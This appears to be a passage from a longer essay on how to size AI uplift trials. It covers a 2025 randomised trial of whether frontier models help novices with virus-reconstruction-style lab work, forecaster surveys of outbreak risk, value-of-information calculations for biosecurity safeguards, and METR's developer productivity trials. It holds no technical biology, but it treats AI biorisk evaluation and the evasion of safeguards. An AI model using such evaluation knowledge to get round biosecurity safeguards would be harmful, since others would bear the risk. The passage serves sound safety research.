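In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran an uplift study, an experiment that compares how people perform a task with and without AI. The study tested whether AI models help people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of work involved in reconstructing a virus. Earlier laboratory studies of this question had ten participants or fewer. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the new study as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology.

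Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, none of which involved a dangerous virus. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, judged by staff who did not know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, was one of the funders, but Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

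### How the trial got its size

The planners used a power calculation, which required a guess at the success rate in each group. They assumed success rates on the three core tasks of 53%, 58.5% and 42% for the internet group, and 58%, 85.5% and 63% for the AI group. They also assumed that people who succeeded at one task would be more likely to succeed at another. In simulations based on these assumptions, 18.8% of people with the internet alone and 40.4% of those with AI succeeded at all three tasks. Detecting that difference with 90% power, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, required about 75 people per group.

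An outcome that requires success at three tasks is very sensitive to errors in the guessed success rates. If each task's true rate is a fifth lower than guessed, the rate for all three falls by about half. The implied rates also depended on the assumed link between tasks. Without it, the guesses would have implied about 13% and 31%.

Those lower figures are close to what outside forecasters expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecasts were 12% with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Active Site first approached the forecasters' organisation in August 2025, the last month of the trial, so the forecasts came too late to affect the trial's size.

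The last two columns of the table are illustrations, calculated with the formula for the planners' test.

| Whose figures | Internet alone | With AI | Power with 75 per group | Needed per group for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 90% | 75 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 75% | 118 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 36% | 388 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 44% | 281 |

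### Few successes and little power

Five of the 76 people with the internet alone (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The power of a trial like this depends mostly on how many people succeed, and that number can be small even in a fairly large trial. If the success rate falls to a third of its value and AI still multiplies it by the same factor, the difference between the groups also falls to about a third. Random variation falls only to about 58% (the square root of a third), so the difference is harder to detect. At the observed rate, an odds ratio of 2 (AI doubles the odds of success) would raise success from 6.6% to 12.3%, or only four or five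 extra successes in a group of 77. Chance alone can easily shift the gap between two groups of that size by three or four successes. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. By the planners' formula, 90% power for an odds ratio of 2 would have required about 440 people per group.

The trial had low power partly because success rates were low and partly because the planners had sized it to detect a very large effect. Their assumed rates amount to an odds ratio of 2.9. Even if 18.8% of the internet group had succeeded, as they expected, the power to detect an odds ratio of 2 would have been only about 57%.

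Low success rates also made the estimated difference between the groups more precise. Its standard 95% interval runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, which excludes both the 22-point gain the planners assumed and the 15-point gap between the forecasters' medians. The trial was quite informative about whether mid-2025 models would let a quarter of novices do this work within eight weeks. It was much less informative about whether the models had doubled a small chance of success, which could matter a great deal if many people try.

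Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI raises success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps. They then divided the work into 22 steps and compared the share of each group that reached each step. The AI group's share was larger for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person who gets past an early step has a better chance of reaching every later one. Hong and colleagues also chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. A future trial could name partial progress as its main outcome from the start. It would need fewer participants, but its result would help a decision only to the extent that partial progress predicts eventual success.

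### What the trial cost and how soon its result aged

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to an essay by one of its investigators for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigator estimated that leading biology benchmarks, which are sets of test questions for AI models, cost a comparable amount, with one at about $0.4 million and another at $2.9 million. The trial's average cost per participant was about $12,400, but most of the total was fixed. Each additional participant would therefore have cost much less, and that lower cost is the relevant one for choosing a sample size.

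The trial also took a team of four more than a year. The METR essay argues that a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. If so, a dollar budget can understate what is given up to run a trial, which includes whatever else those people could have done.

Developers launched four frontier models during the trial. Participants in the AI group got access to new releases from the three companies as they appeared, including one on 7 August and another on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The result therefore describes a changing mixture of models. Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. If we assume, for illustration, that such a result can guide decisions for a year from the start of the trial, almost two-thirds of that year had passed by publication. Delay also reduced the number of people who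 could benefit from the breech trial, but the treatment it studied stayed the same.

The newest follow-up, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. In one of the core tasks, only 29 of the 77 people with AI had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. So a lack of hands-on skill was probably not the only barrier, and the same trial with newer models could find more uplift. Someone using the 2025 result as a prior for current models should widen it and shift it upwards.

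The METR essay suggests running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. Companies would release models without waiting for a trial, then tighten the safeguards if a later trial found a problem. This resembles the choice in the breech case between adopting early turning at once and waiting for the trial, and it also depends on the cost of reversing the decision. The essay acknowledges that the plan fails for releases that can't be undone. A developer can't recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights.

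### A change of belief and a change of action

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down, but only 26 of the 65 (40%) did. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

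This change is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The trial measured only what novices can do in a laboratory with and without AI. The risk also depends on how many people would try, what materials they could get and what experts might do with the same models.

A lower estimate has value in an EVSI calculation only if it leads somebody to act differently. Suppose a government follows the median forecaster and pays for an extra safeguard whenever the estimated annual risk is above 0.25%. It would have paid for the safeguard before the trial but not after. With a threshold of 0.1% or 1%, the same revision would not have changed its decision. The METR essay calls the downward revisions helpful for decision-making, but neither it nor Parry and colleagues identify a safeguard, model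 release or rule that changed because of the trial.

The trial may still have been worth its cost, because its EVSI depended on what seemed possible beforehand. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, and a result like that might well have led a company or government to add safeguards. The METR essay also advises companies to work out in advance which results would make them deploy safeguards, which an analyst needs to know to calculate an EVSI.

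The trial may also make later studies more useful. People used to disagree sharply about how well novices could do with the internet alone, and future results can now be compared with a measured rate.

### If the priors are wrong

Both the planners and the outside experts made badly wrong forecasts, which is a serious objection to the whole method. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, had the least accurate median forecasts of the three groups. An EVSI calculated from their beliefs would have been precise but unreliable, because the inputs were bad.

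But anyone who rejects EVSI because it depends on guesses should also reject the power calculation, which used guesses of the same kind. The power calculation also treated its guesses as certain, so the figure of 90% was correct only if both were right. With equal weight on the figures from the planners, the virologists and the superforecasters, the expected power would have been about 57%.

A prior can also allow for large errors if it is spread out enough. Suppose the planners' knowledge of the internet group had been worth no more than a test of ten novices in which two succeeded. The corresponding prior gives an 11% probability that the true success rate is 6.6% or lower, so the observed rate would not have been very surprising. This approach fails for the AI group, where a prior based on ten novices with four successes gives less than a 0.1% probability that the true rate is 5.2% or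 lower.

The mistake there is using a separate prior for each group. If the tasks are harder than expected, both groups will do badly, so the prior should include one unknown for task difficulty and another for how much AI helps. Planners with such a prior would have seen that very few people in either group might succeed. They might then have chosen an easier main outcome or run a larger pilot, which Hong and colleagues recommend for future studies. The problem would have been difficult to fix during the trial because all 153 participants were randomised in a single batch.

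This answers only part of the objection. A wide prior usually makes a study look more valuable because it leaves more to learn, so someone who wants to run a study can justify it by claiming to know very little. This is another reason to report the result under several priors, including one from someone who doubts the study is worthwhile.

### Sizing a trial without a prior

Minimax regret avoids the prior altogether. This is the approach of Manski and Tetenov, who choose a sample large enough to keep regret, the expected loss from a wrong choice, below a chosen level ε even in the worst case. For two treatments, if the decision-maker picks the one with the better average result, it is enough to have

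n ≥ (R/ε)² / (2e)

people per arm, where R is the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes for one person and e is about 2.718. For a yes-or-no outcome, R is 1, so an ε of 5 percentage points requires 74 people per arm.

They apply a version for more than two treatments to a real trial of seven drugs for high blood pressure. The outcome was whether a patient's blood pressure reached a target, and the trial's investigators had called a difference of 15 percentage points clinically important. With ε set to 15 points, 81 patients per arm are enough, while the trial had between 178 and 188 per arm.

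These formulas are cautious. For two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, Manski and Tetenov also calculated the exact minimum, in people per arm:

| Largest acceptable regret | Pick the better result | Require significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 145 | 3,488 |
| 3 points | 17 | 382 |
| 5 points | 6 | 138 |
| 10 points | 2 | 33 |

The numbers in the middle column are small because regret is the difference between treatments multiplied by the probability of choosing the worse one. Even a small trial rarely misses a large difference, and missing a small one does little harm. A significance test needs far more people because the old treatment stays in use whenever the evidence is inconclusive, even if the new one is probably better. Manski reports that later work with Tetenov also found that sizing trials by regret requires far fewer people than power calculations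 do.

Suppose a regulator should add a safeguard if AI raises novices' success rate by more than some break-even number of percentage points. Suppose also that each point between the true uplift and break-even does the same harm whether the regulator wrongly adds the safeguard or wrongly leaves it out. With 76 people per group, a regulator who adds the safeguard whenever the estimated uplift is above break-even has a worst-case regret of about 1.4 points. One who adds it only if the uplift is significantly above break-even has a worst-case regret of nearly 7 points. These worst cases occur when about half of the participants succeed. The success rates observed in the trial were low, which left it with little power but also made the estimate of the difference more precise. If the true rates are close to those observed, the regret under the first rule is at most about 0.6 points.

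Whether 1.4 points is acceptable depends on how much harm each point does, which the method can't determine. When the risk is mass death, missing a danger may also be far worse than requiring a needless safeguard, in which case the regulator should not weigh the two errors equally.

The planner's limits on the unknown effect can also matter. *How Much to Experiment?* shows that, when participants come from the population that will receive the winning treatment, minimax regret may give no guidance on sample size unless the planner sets an upper limit on the effect. If the effect could be arbitrarily large, so could the harm to participants who get the worse treatment, whatever the size of the trial. Even when the planner sets a limit, the best sample size can change substantially with it. This is less of a problem for an uplift study, because success rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage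 points, and a novice assigned to the internet alone loses little.

*When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) adds the cost of research to the basic rule, for someone who has the results of a first study and can act now or pay for more data. The best rule minimises the worst-case total of the expected loss from a wrong choice and the expected cost of continuing. Under this rule, the decision-maker should collect more data if the first estimate falls within an interval around break-even, and otherwise should act on the estimate. The width of the interval, measured in standard errors, depends on the cost of more data instead of a conventional 5% error rate.

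Under this rule, the value of more data from the laboratory trial again depends on the break-even point. The estimated effect of AI was −1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.8. If any positive uplift would justify a safeguard, the estimate is only 0.4 standard errors from break-even, and more data would be worth collecting if the cost were low enough. If only an uplift above 10 points would justify a safeguard, the estimate is three standard errors away, and the case for more data on the mid-2025 models is much weaker.

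## Sizing a repeat of the laboratory trial by its net benefit

Active Site is running its novice trial again with newer models. MATS's *Active Site*, a page for applicants to an AI safety fellowship, mentions a new 2026 uplift study with data that fellows will be able to analyse. Planners of such a trial could choose its size by the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), as the calculation below illustrates. The figures for outbreak risk come from surveys of forecasters, while the cost of the safeguard, the prior and the cost per participant are assumptions.

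### What a point of uplift costs

Suppose a government agency must decide whether AI companies should add a safeguard to their models for the next six months. The safeguard costs $500 million, including building it, running it and the lost value of the useful requests it blocks. The essay on the 2025 trial for METR (2026) notes that safeguards sometimes refuse ordinary scientific questions, so part of this cost falls on researchers. Assume for now that the safeguard removes all the outbreak risk that AI adds.

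Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026. If 5% of the AI group succeeded, the median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak was 0.3% a year. If 25% succeeded with AI and still 5% without it, the median forecast was 0.7%. An uplift of 20 percentage points thus adds 0.4 points of annual risk. At $1 trillion per outbreak, that is $4 billion a year, or $100 million per point of uplift over six months, so the safeguard breaks even at an uplift of 5 points.

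This assumes that harm rises linearly with uplift. The forecasters' third answer fits that fairly well. They put the risk at 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded, which is about 0.022 percentage points of risk per point of uplift, compared with 0.020 for the smaller rise. But the lowest uplift in these figures is 20 points, and the decision depends on the harm at an uplift of around 5 points.

The prior for uplift is normal with a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 5. The mean reflects a guess that newer models help a little more than those of 2025, when Hong and colleagues found 5.2% success with AI and 6.6% without it. Uplift has a 34% chance of exceeding break-even, so without a trial the agency would leave the safeguard out.

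Each added participant costs $6,000, so participants account for about $0.9 million of the 2025 trial's $1.9 million cost. The other $1 million is fixed.

### The best size

If about 7% of people succeed with the internet alone and 10% with AI, the standard error of the estimated uplift is 39.4/√n percentage points, where n is the number of people per arm. The formula for two actions then gives an expected value of perfect information (EVPI) of $115 million and the following results for trials.

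| People per arm | EVSI | Cost of participants | ENBS before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | $69 million | $0.9 million | $68 million |
| 300 | $99 million | $3.6 million | $95 million |
| 640 | $107 million | $7.7 million | $99 million |
| 1,000 | $110 million | $12.0 million | $98 million |

The best size is about 640 per arm, but any size from 400 to 1,000 gives a net benefit within $2 million of the maximum.

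Even a trial the size of the first one is worth far more than it costs. With 75 people per arm, the agency would add the safeguard if at least five more people succeeded with AI than without, an estimated uplift of about 6.7 points. Under the prior, the chance of that is 29%. When it happens, the agency would expect an average gain of $233 million from the safeguard after its cost. Yet under the 2025 planners' test, this trial would have only 16% power to detect an uplift of 3 points. A trial with 90% power would need about 1,480 people per arm. It would cost $10 million more than a trial of the best size, and its ENBS would be about $6 million lower.

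A trial with 640 people per arm would be more than eight times the size of the 2025 trial, and laboratory space and staff would probably run out long before the money did. A trial with 300 per arm achieves 96% of the maximum ENBS and seems much more feasible, though even that may be too many for one team.

The agency should compare the updated estimate of uplift with 5 points, because using a different threshold can lower the EVSI. Suppose it instead adds the safeguard whenever uplift is significantly above zero, by the same one-sided test. With 75 per arm, this rule barely lowers the EVSI, because an estimate has to be above 7.5 points to be significant. With larger trials, the EVSI under this rule falls from $91 million at 300 per arm to $76 million at 1,000 and $42 million at 10,000. This is because a very large trial can provide convincing evidence that uplift is only 1 point, and the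 agency would then spend $500 million to prevent $100 million of expected harm.

### Changing one assumption at a time

**The safeguard costs $100 million.** Break-even falls to 1 point, below the prior mean, so the agency adds the safeguard unless a trial shows that it isn't needed. Dropping the safeguard can save at most $100 million, so the EVPI can't exceed that. The formula still gives $115 million, which is too high, because the prior mean is again 2 points from break-even.

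The error comes from the normal prior, which gives a 27% chance that AI makes novices worse at the work. The formula counts this as a benefit that the safeguard would remove. If a negative uplift instead counts as zero, the EVPI is about $31 million. A trial with 75 participants per arm is then worth $1.4 million, less than it costs, while one with 640 per arm is worth about $18 million. In the main case, the value comes from finding a high uplift, so the same correction lowers the EVSI with 75 per arm only from $69 million to about $64 million and hardly changes it for the larger trials.

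**The safeguard costs $1.5 billion.** Break-even rises to 15 points. Perfect information is worth only $1.4 million, and no trial is worth running.

If the safeguard removes half of the added risk, the agency would need an uplift of 10 points to justify the same $500 million. The EVPI would drop from $115 million to $9 million.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this assumption from a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert thought the annual risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. With countermeasures, the experts put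 the risk at 0.4%, which would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. But those countermeasures went well beyond a safeguard on a chatbot. AI companies had to keep their models' weights private and prevent users from evading the safeguards, and major economies had to require makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An agency with power over AI companies alone should expect a smaller reduction in risk, because it could not impose the screening.

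**If the prior is tighter**, with a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 5, the EVPI is still $17 million, but trials are a poor way to obtain that value. A trial with 75 per arm is worth only about $170,000, because it would almost never change the decision. The best size is about 450 per arm, but its ENBS before fixed costs is $0.4 million and the fixed costs are $1 million, so the agency should leave the safeguard out and run no trial.

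The forecasters' predictions would support an even tighter prior. After learning the 2025 result, they gave a median forecast of 7% success with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. If the internet group again succeeded 6.6% of the time, the median forecast for 2026 would imply an uplift of less than half a percentage point. Someone whose prior had that mean and a standard deviation matching the spread of the forecasts would pay a few hundred dollars for perfect information.

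That would be badly overconfident. The spread shows how much the forecasters' best guesses differed, but each forecaster may have been much less certain than the spread suggests. The same panel's median forecast for the 2025 AI group was 22 points too high. Forecasts about AI can also be too low. Most respondents to the 2025 expert survey expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. We might also expect more from newer models, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors that held novices back. A standard deviation of 5 points is easier to defend than 1 or 2, though it is still a judgement.

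**The result arrives after three months.** The trial can improve the decision for only half of the period. If the cost of the safeguard also accrues evenly over time, every EVSI in the table halves. The best size falls to about 440 per arm, and its ENBS falls to $46 million. Taking three months to build the safeguard after the result has the same effect. This supports the METR essay's advice that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows the need for them.

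The 2025 trial's results took nearly eight months to appear. If a repeat took as long, the six months would be over before anyone could act on its results, and the ENBS would be negative at every sample size unless the results also informed later decisions. A government agency could ask to see the results before publication, and this early access might be worth more to it than several hundred extra participants.

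### When each point costs fifty times as much

A different model of the risk produces far larger losses. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the chance that an individual, or a group of up to five, deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with the necessary resources
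- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who could do so without being stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the probability that an attack becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates the first four separately for biologists with laboratory PhDs, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else. Without further help from AI, the annual risk is 0.15%. In the main scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months from 1% to 11%, and also helps people plan an attack. The annual risk then rises to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At about $8.75 million per death, the extra 12,000 deaths equal roughly $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion.

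If a point of uplift in Righetti's scenario means the same as a point in the laboratory trial, each point costs $5 billion over six months, 50 times the earlier figure. The cost is higher because each point adds 4.5 times as much risk as in Parry and colleagues' survey, and each epidemic does about 11 times as much damage. Pricing each outbreak at $1 trillion means assuming that it is close to the smallest that Parry and colleagues count, while Righetti assumes about 2.5 million deaths.

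The $500 million safeguard now breaks even at 0.1 points. At the prior mean of 3 points, AI would cause an expected $15 billion of harm in six months, 30 times the cost of the safeguard. The agency should therefore add it without waiting for a trial. Even at the low end of Righetti's range, the safeguard breaks even at 1 point.

A trial could now help only by showing that the safeguard is unnecessary. To do that, it would have to distinguish an uplift of zero from one of a few tenths of a point. Getting the standard error down to 0.1 points would take about 155,000 people per arm and cost $1.9 billion, nearly four times as much as the safeguard. If a negative uplift again counts as zero, the EVPI is about $139 million, but a trial with 640 people per arm is worth only about $1 million, and no trial of any size would recover its cost.

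Raising the stakes fifty-fold has cut the best trial from 640 people per arm to none. A study is valuable only if it could plausibly change the decision, so high stakes alone do not justify a large one. They can justify one when the response is also expensive. Suppose the agency could withdraw the models for six months at a cost of $25 billion. Break-even is again 5 points, every value is 50 times as large as in the main case, and the best trial has about 4,800 people per arm. An agency that accepts Righetti's figures might therefore add the cheap safeguard at once and use a trial to decide whether to withdraw the models.

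The figure of $5 billion per point is doubtful, partly because Righetti's measure is harder than the trial's. In the trial, novices had eight weeks and worked with a harmless virus that Active Site describes as generally simpler to build than influenza. Ten points of uplift on the trial's tasks would probably mean fewer than ten on Righetti's measure.

Better laboratory skills also account for only part of the rise in risk. Multiplying out Righetti's central estimates shows that the move from 1% to 11% among science graduates accounts for about a third of the added risk when nothing else changes. The rest comes from assumptions that AI would also help PhD biologists and people without science degrees, and that more people would try if success looked more likely. If the agency counts only that third, break-even is about 0.3 points and the decision is the same.

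The estimate is also too low because Righetti's figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are medians across many simulations, and a net benefit calculation needs means. The distribution has a long upper tail, and if it is roughly lognormal, the published ranges imply means about four times as high. This would lower break-even further.

### What the experts disagree about

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were close to Righetti's, with a rise in annual risk from 0.1% to 0.6%. But they had read a draft that contained Righetti's reasoning, which may have made their answers more alike. Even so, some reviewers gave 90% ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap.

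Parry and colleagues' forecasters disagreed enough that their estimates lead to three different decisions. The table compares the median forecaster in the first survey with those at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The comparison assumes that if a repeat found 20 points of uplift, each would raise their estimate by the same proportion as the median forecaster.

| Forecaster's initial annual risk | Harm per point over six months | Break-even uplift | Decision before a trial |
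|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | $1.7 million | 300 points | Never add the safeguard |
| 0.3% | $100 million | 5 points | Leave it out unless a trial finds high uplift |
| 1% | $333 million | 1.5 points | Add it now |

An uplift of 300 points is impossible, so no trial could change the first forecaster's mind about the safeguard. The forecasts converged after the panelists learned the 2025 result and saw one another's answers, but the same people answered both surveys, and their agreement does not make the forecasts accurate.

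An agency that gives these three views equal weight should use the average harm per point, $145 million, rather than the median, $100 million, because net benefit is proportional to the harm and the trial provides no information about the harm. Using the average lowers break-even to 3.4 points. High estimates strongly affect such an average. In a panel of 77, one person who puts the risk at 10% raises the mean by 0.13 points and barely affects the median.

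Under the same three views, if a negative uplift counts as zero, learning the true uplift would be worth about $200 million to this agency, and learning which of the three forecasters is right about the harm would be worth about the same. A laboratory trial addresses only the uplift. Righetti considers the share of people who would try to make a virus especially hard to estimate from public evidence, because records leave out many failed or abandoned plots, but suggests that government agencies with private information may be better able to narrow the estimate. If so, an intelligence review might be better value than doubling the size of a trial, and it would probably cost less.

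The dollar value assigned to an outbreak matters just as much. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) treats $220 billion of damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, or $2.2 million per death. If the agency values an outbreak at $220 billion instead of $1 trillion, break-even rises to about 23 points and the EVPI falls from $115 million to about $1,000. The $220 billion figure understates the average loss because it is the minimum for an event to count in the paper's forecasts. Still, the result depends heavily on the value assigned to an outbreak, which no trial can measure.

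Another weakness of conditional forecasts is that people may not revise their beliefs as they said they would. In the 2025 expert survey, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. Williams and colleagues found that AI already had. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed a panel later that year, its median was still 0.3%. The two panels were different, so this is only weak evidence that anyone failed to revise, but the figure of $100 million per point depends on this kind of forecast. If a real finding of 25% success moved the experts by half as much as they predicted, and the agency followed them, the agency's break-even would double to 10 points.

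### Who bears the losses

So far, the agency has counted every cost and every loss, whoever bears it. An AI company would count differently, because it pays for much of the safeguard, while most of the harm from an outbreak would fall on other people around the world. Suppose a company pays the full $500 million and expects to bear 1% of the losses from an outbreak, through lawsuits or lost business. Its break-even is 500 points of uplift, so it would never add the safeguard on these grounds, and the trial would therefore be worth nothing to it.

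A national government has a weaker form of the same problem. If it counts a quarter of the world's losses but the whole cost of the safeguard, break-even is 20 points and perfect information is worth about $11,000. The trial worth $99 million to the world is then not worth running for any one country, as with the breech trial in Britain and Australia. The METR essay suggests that companies could pool their contributions or government AI safety institutes could run the trials. A trial of the best size costs roughly $9 million, including fixed costs. Whoever pays for it also has the harder task of getting companies to act on a result that costs them $500 million.

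## Uplift studies with very few participants

The best size for the repeat laboratory trial was about 640 people per arm, but most teams that study AI uplift can recruit far fewer. Two studies from 2025 had 16 and 10 participants. Whether that is too few depends on how many tasks each person does, how much people differ, and how large an effect would change a decision.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

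*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of whether AI tools make skilled programmers faster. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed. Tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

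Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in ability between developers mostly cancel out. The analysis also adjusts for how long the developer had expected each task to take, which removes more noise.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval of 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Machine learning experts had forecast a cut of 38%, and economists 39%.

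Sixteen developers were more than enough to rule out the forecast saving of 38%, because the estimate is about eight standard errors from it on the logarithmic scale that the analysis uses. The trial is much less useful to someone whose break-even point is closer to the result. For example, a firm might accept tasks that take 10% longer, because some developers said that work with AI took less effort. The estimate is only one standard error from that break-even point.

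### How many people and how many tasks

The sample size could be 16 or 246, depending on whom the decision affects. If it concerns only these developers, more tasks are enough to make the answer precise. If it concerns other developers like them, the number of people matters too, because AI may help some people more than others. With m people who do k tasks each, the variance of the estimated average effect is

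τ²/m + σ²/(mk)

where τ² is the variance of the true effect between people and σ² is the noise within a person. (When a person does half of the tasks with AI, σ² is about four times the variance of a single task's result.) Extra tasks per person shrink only the second term. With 16 people, the variance can't fall below τ²/16 however many tasks they do.

Suppose each person costs C to recruit and train, and each task costs c. A budget B then pays for m = B/(C + ck) people, and the variance becomes

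(τ² + σ²/k)(C + ck)/B = (τ²C + σ²c + τ²ck + σ²C/k)/B

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on k. Their sum is smallest where τ²c = σ²C/k², which gives

k = √((C/c) × (σ²/τ²))

Each participant should do more tasks if participants are expensive to recruit or their results are noisy, and fewer if the effect varies a lot between people. The formula doesn't include the budget, so a planner can choose k first and then the m with the highest ENBS.

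For example, if a developer is paid $150 an hour and each task takes two hours, c is $300. Becker and colleagues put the overhead at under five hours per developer, or at most $750 in pay. With an assumed $2,250 of staff time for recruiting, training and checking recordings, C is $3,000. The published interval implies a σ² of about 1.53 on the logarithmic scale, if the interval reflects only task noise. If the true effect also varies between developers with an assumed standard deviation of 0.2, or roughly 20 percentage points, then k is √(10 × 1.53/0.04), or about 20 tasks per developer.

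The table shows other ways to spend the same budget of about $122,000, with developers and total tasks rounded.

| Tasks per developer | Developers | Total tasks | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 70 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 9.8 |
| 15 (as in the trial) | 16 | 250 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 14 | 270 | 9.3 |
| 40 | 8 | 320 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 4 | 370 | 12.2 |

METR's mix was almost ideal under these assumptions, and anything from 10 to 40 tasks per developer would have done nearly as well. This wide range is reassuring because the best number depends on τ, which nobody knows in advance. It is about 10 tasks if τ is 0.4 and about 39 if τ is 0.1.

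The trial itself provides little information about τ. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed 75% of the developers, but this is weak evidence that it helped the other quarter. Each developer did about 15 tasks, so an individual's estimate has a standard error of around 32 points. Even if AI slowed every developer by exactly 19%, about 29% of them would appear to have sped up by chance.

If τ is 0.2 and the decision concerns other developers, the interval should run from about 1% faster to 43% slower. Becker and colleagues did not group the data by developer in their main analysis, partly because they had not picked the developers at random. Grouping gave similar intervals, and resampling developers and then their tasks gave somewhat wider ones. This suggests τ is not very large, although 16 people are too few to estimate it well.

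The formula does not help much with the laboratory trial, where each novice was in only one arm and worked through the same tasks. A novice who has learned a technique with AI can't unlearn it before trying again without AI. Differences in ability therefore stay in the comparison between arms, and the only way to average them out is to recruit more people.

### More developers, less reliable data

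METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom came from the first trial. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR's *February 2026 progress report* concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but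 that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

Recruiting more developers would not solve this. Suppose that, after the best available correction, the remaining bias has a standard deviation of 15 points. The estimate for the new developers has a standard error of about 6.3 points from chance, so the total uncertainty is about 16.3 points. Doubling the sample would reduce the total only to about 15.7 points. An EVSI calculation that leaves out the bias would greatly overstate the value of the additional developers.

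METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. If tasks again averaged two hours, this saved about $160,000 on 800 tasks. METR believes the lower pay added to the selection problem, though developers' rising expectations of AI were the main cause. Paying participants less can therefore reduce the quality of the data, so the cheapest recruits may not be the best value.

METR is now considering shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, which more people might complete as assigned. It could also give developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose, or assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The latter would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects even more developers to refuse, and differences in ability between developers would again affect the comparison.

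Questionnaires are much cheaper. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI had tripled their speed and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Developers in that trial misjudged even the direction of the effect, so survey results need to be corrected for a bias that may be larger than the effect. A small trial could estimate that bias by measuring both actual and reported speed in the same people.

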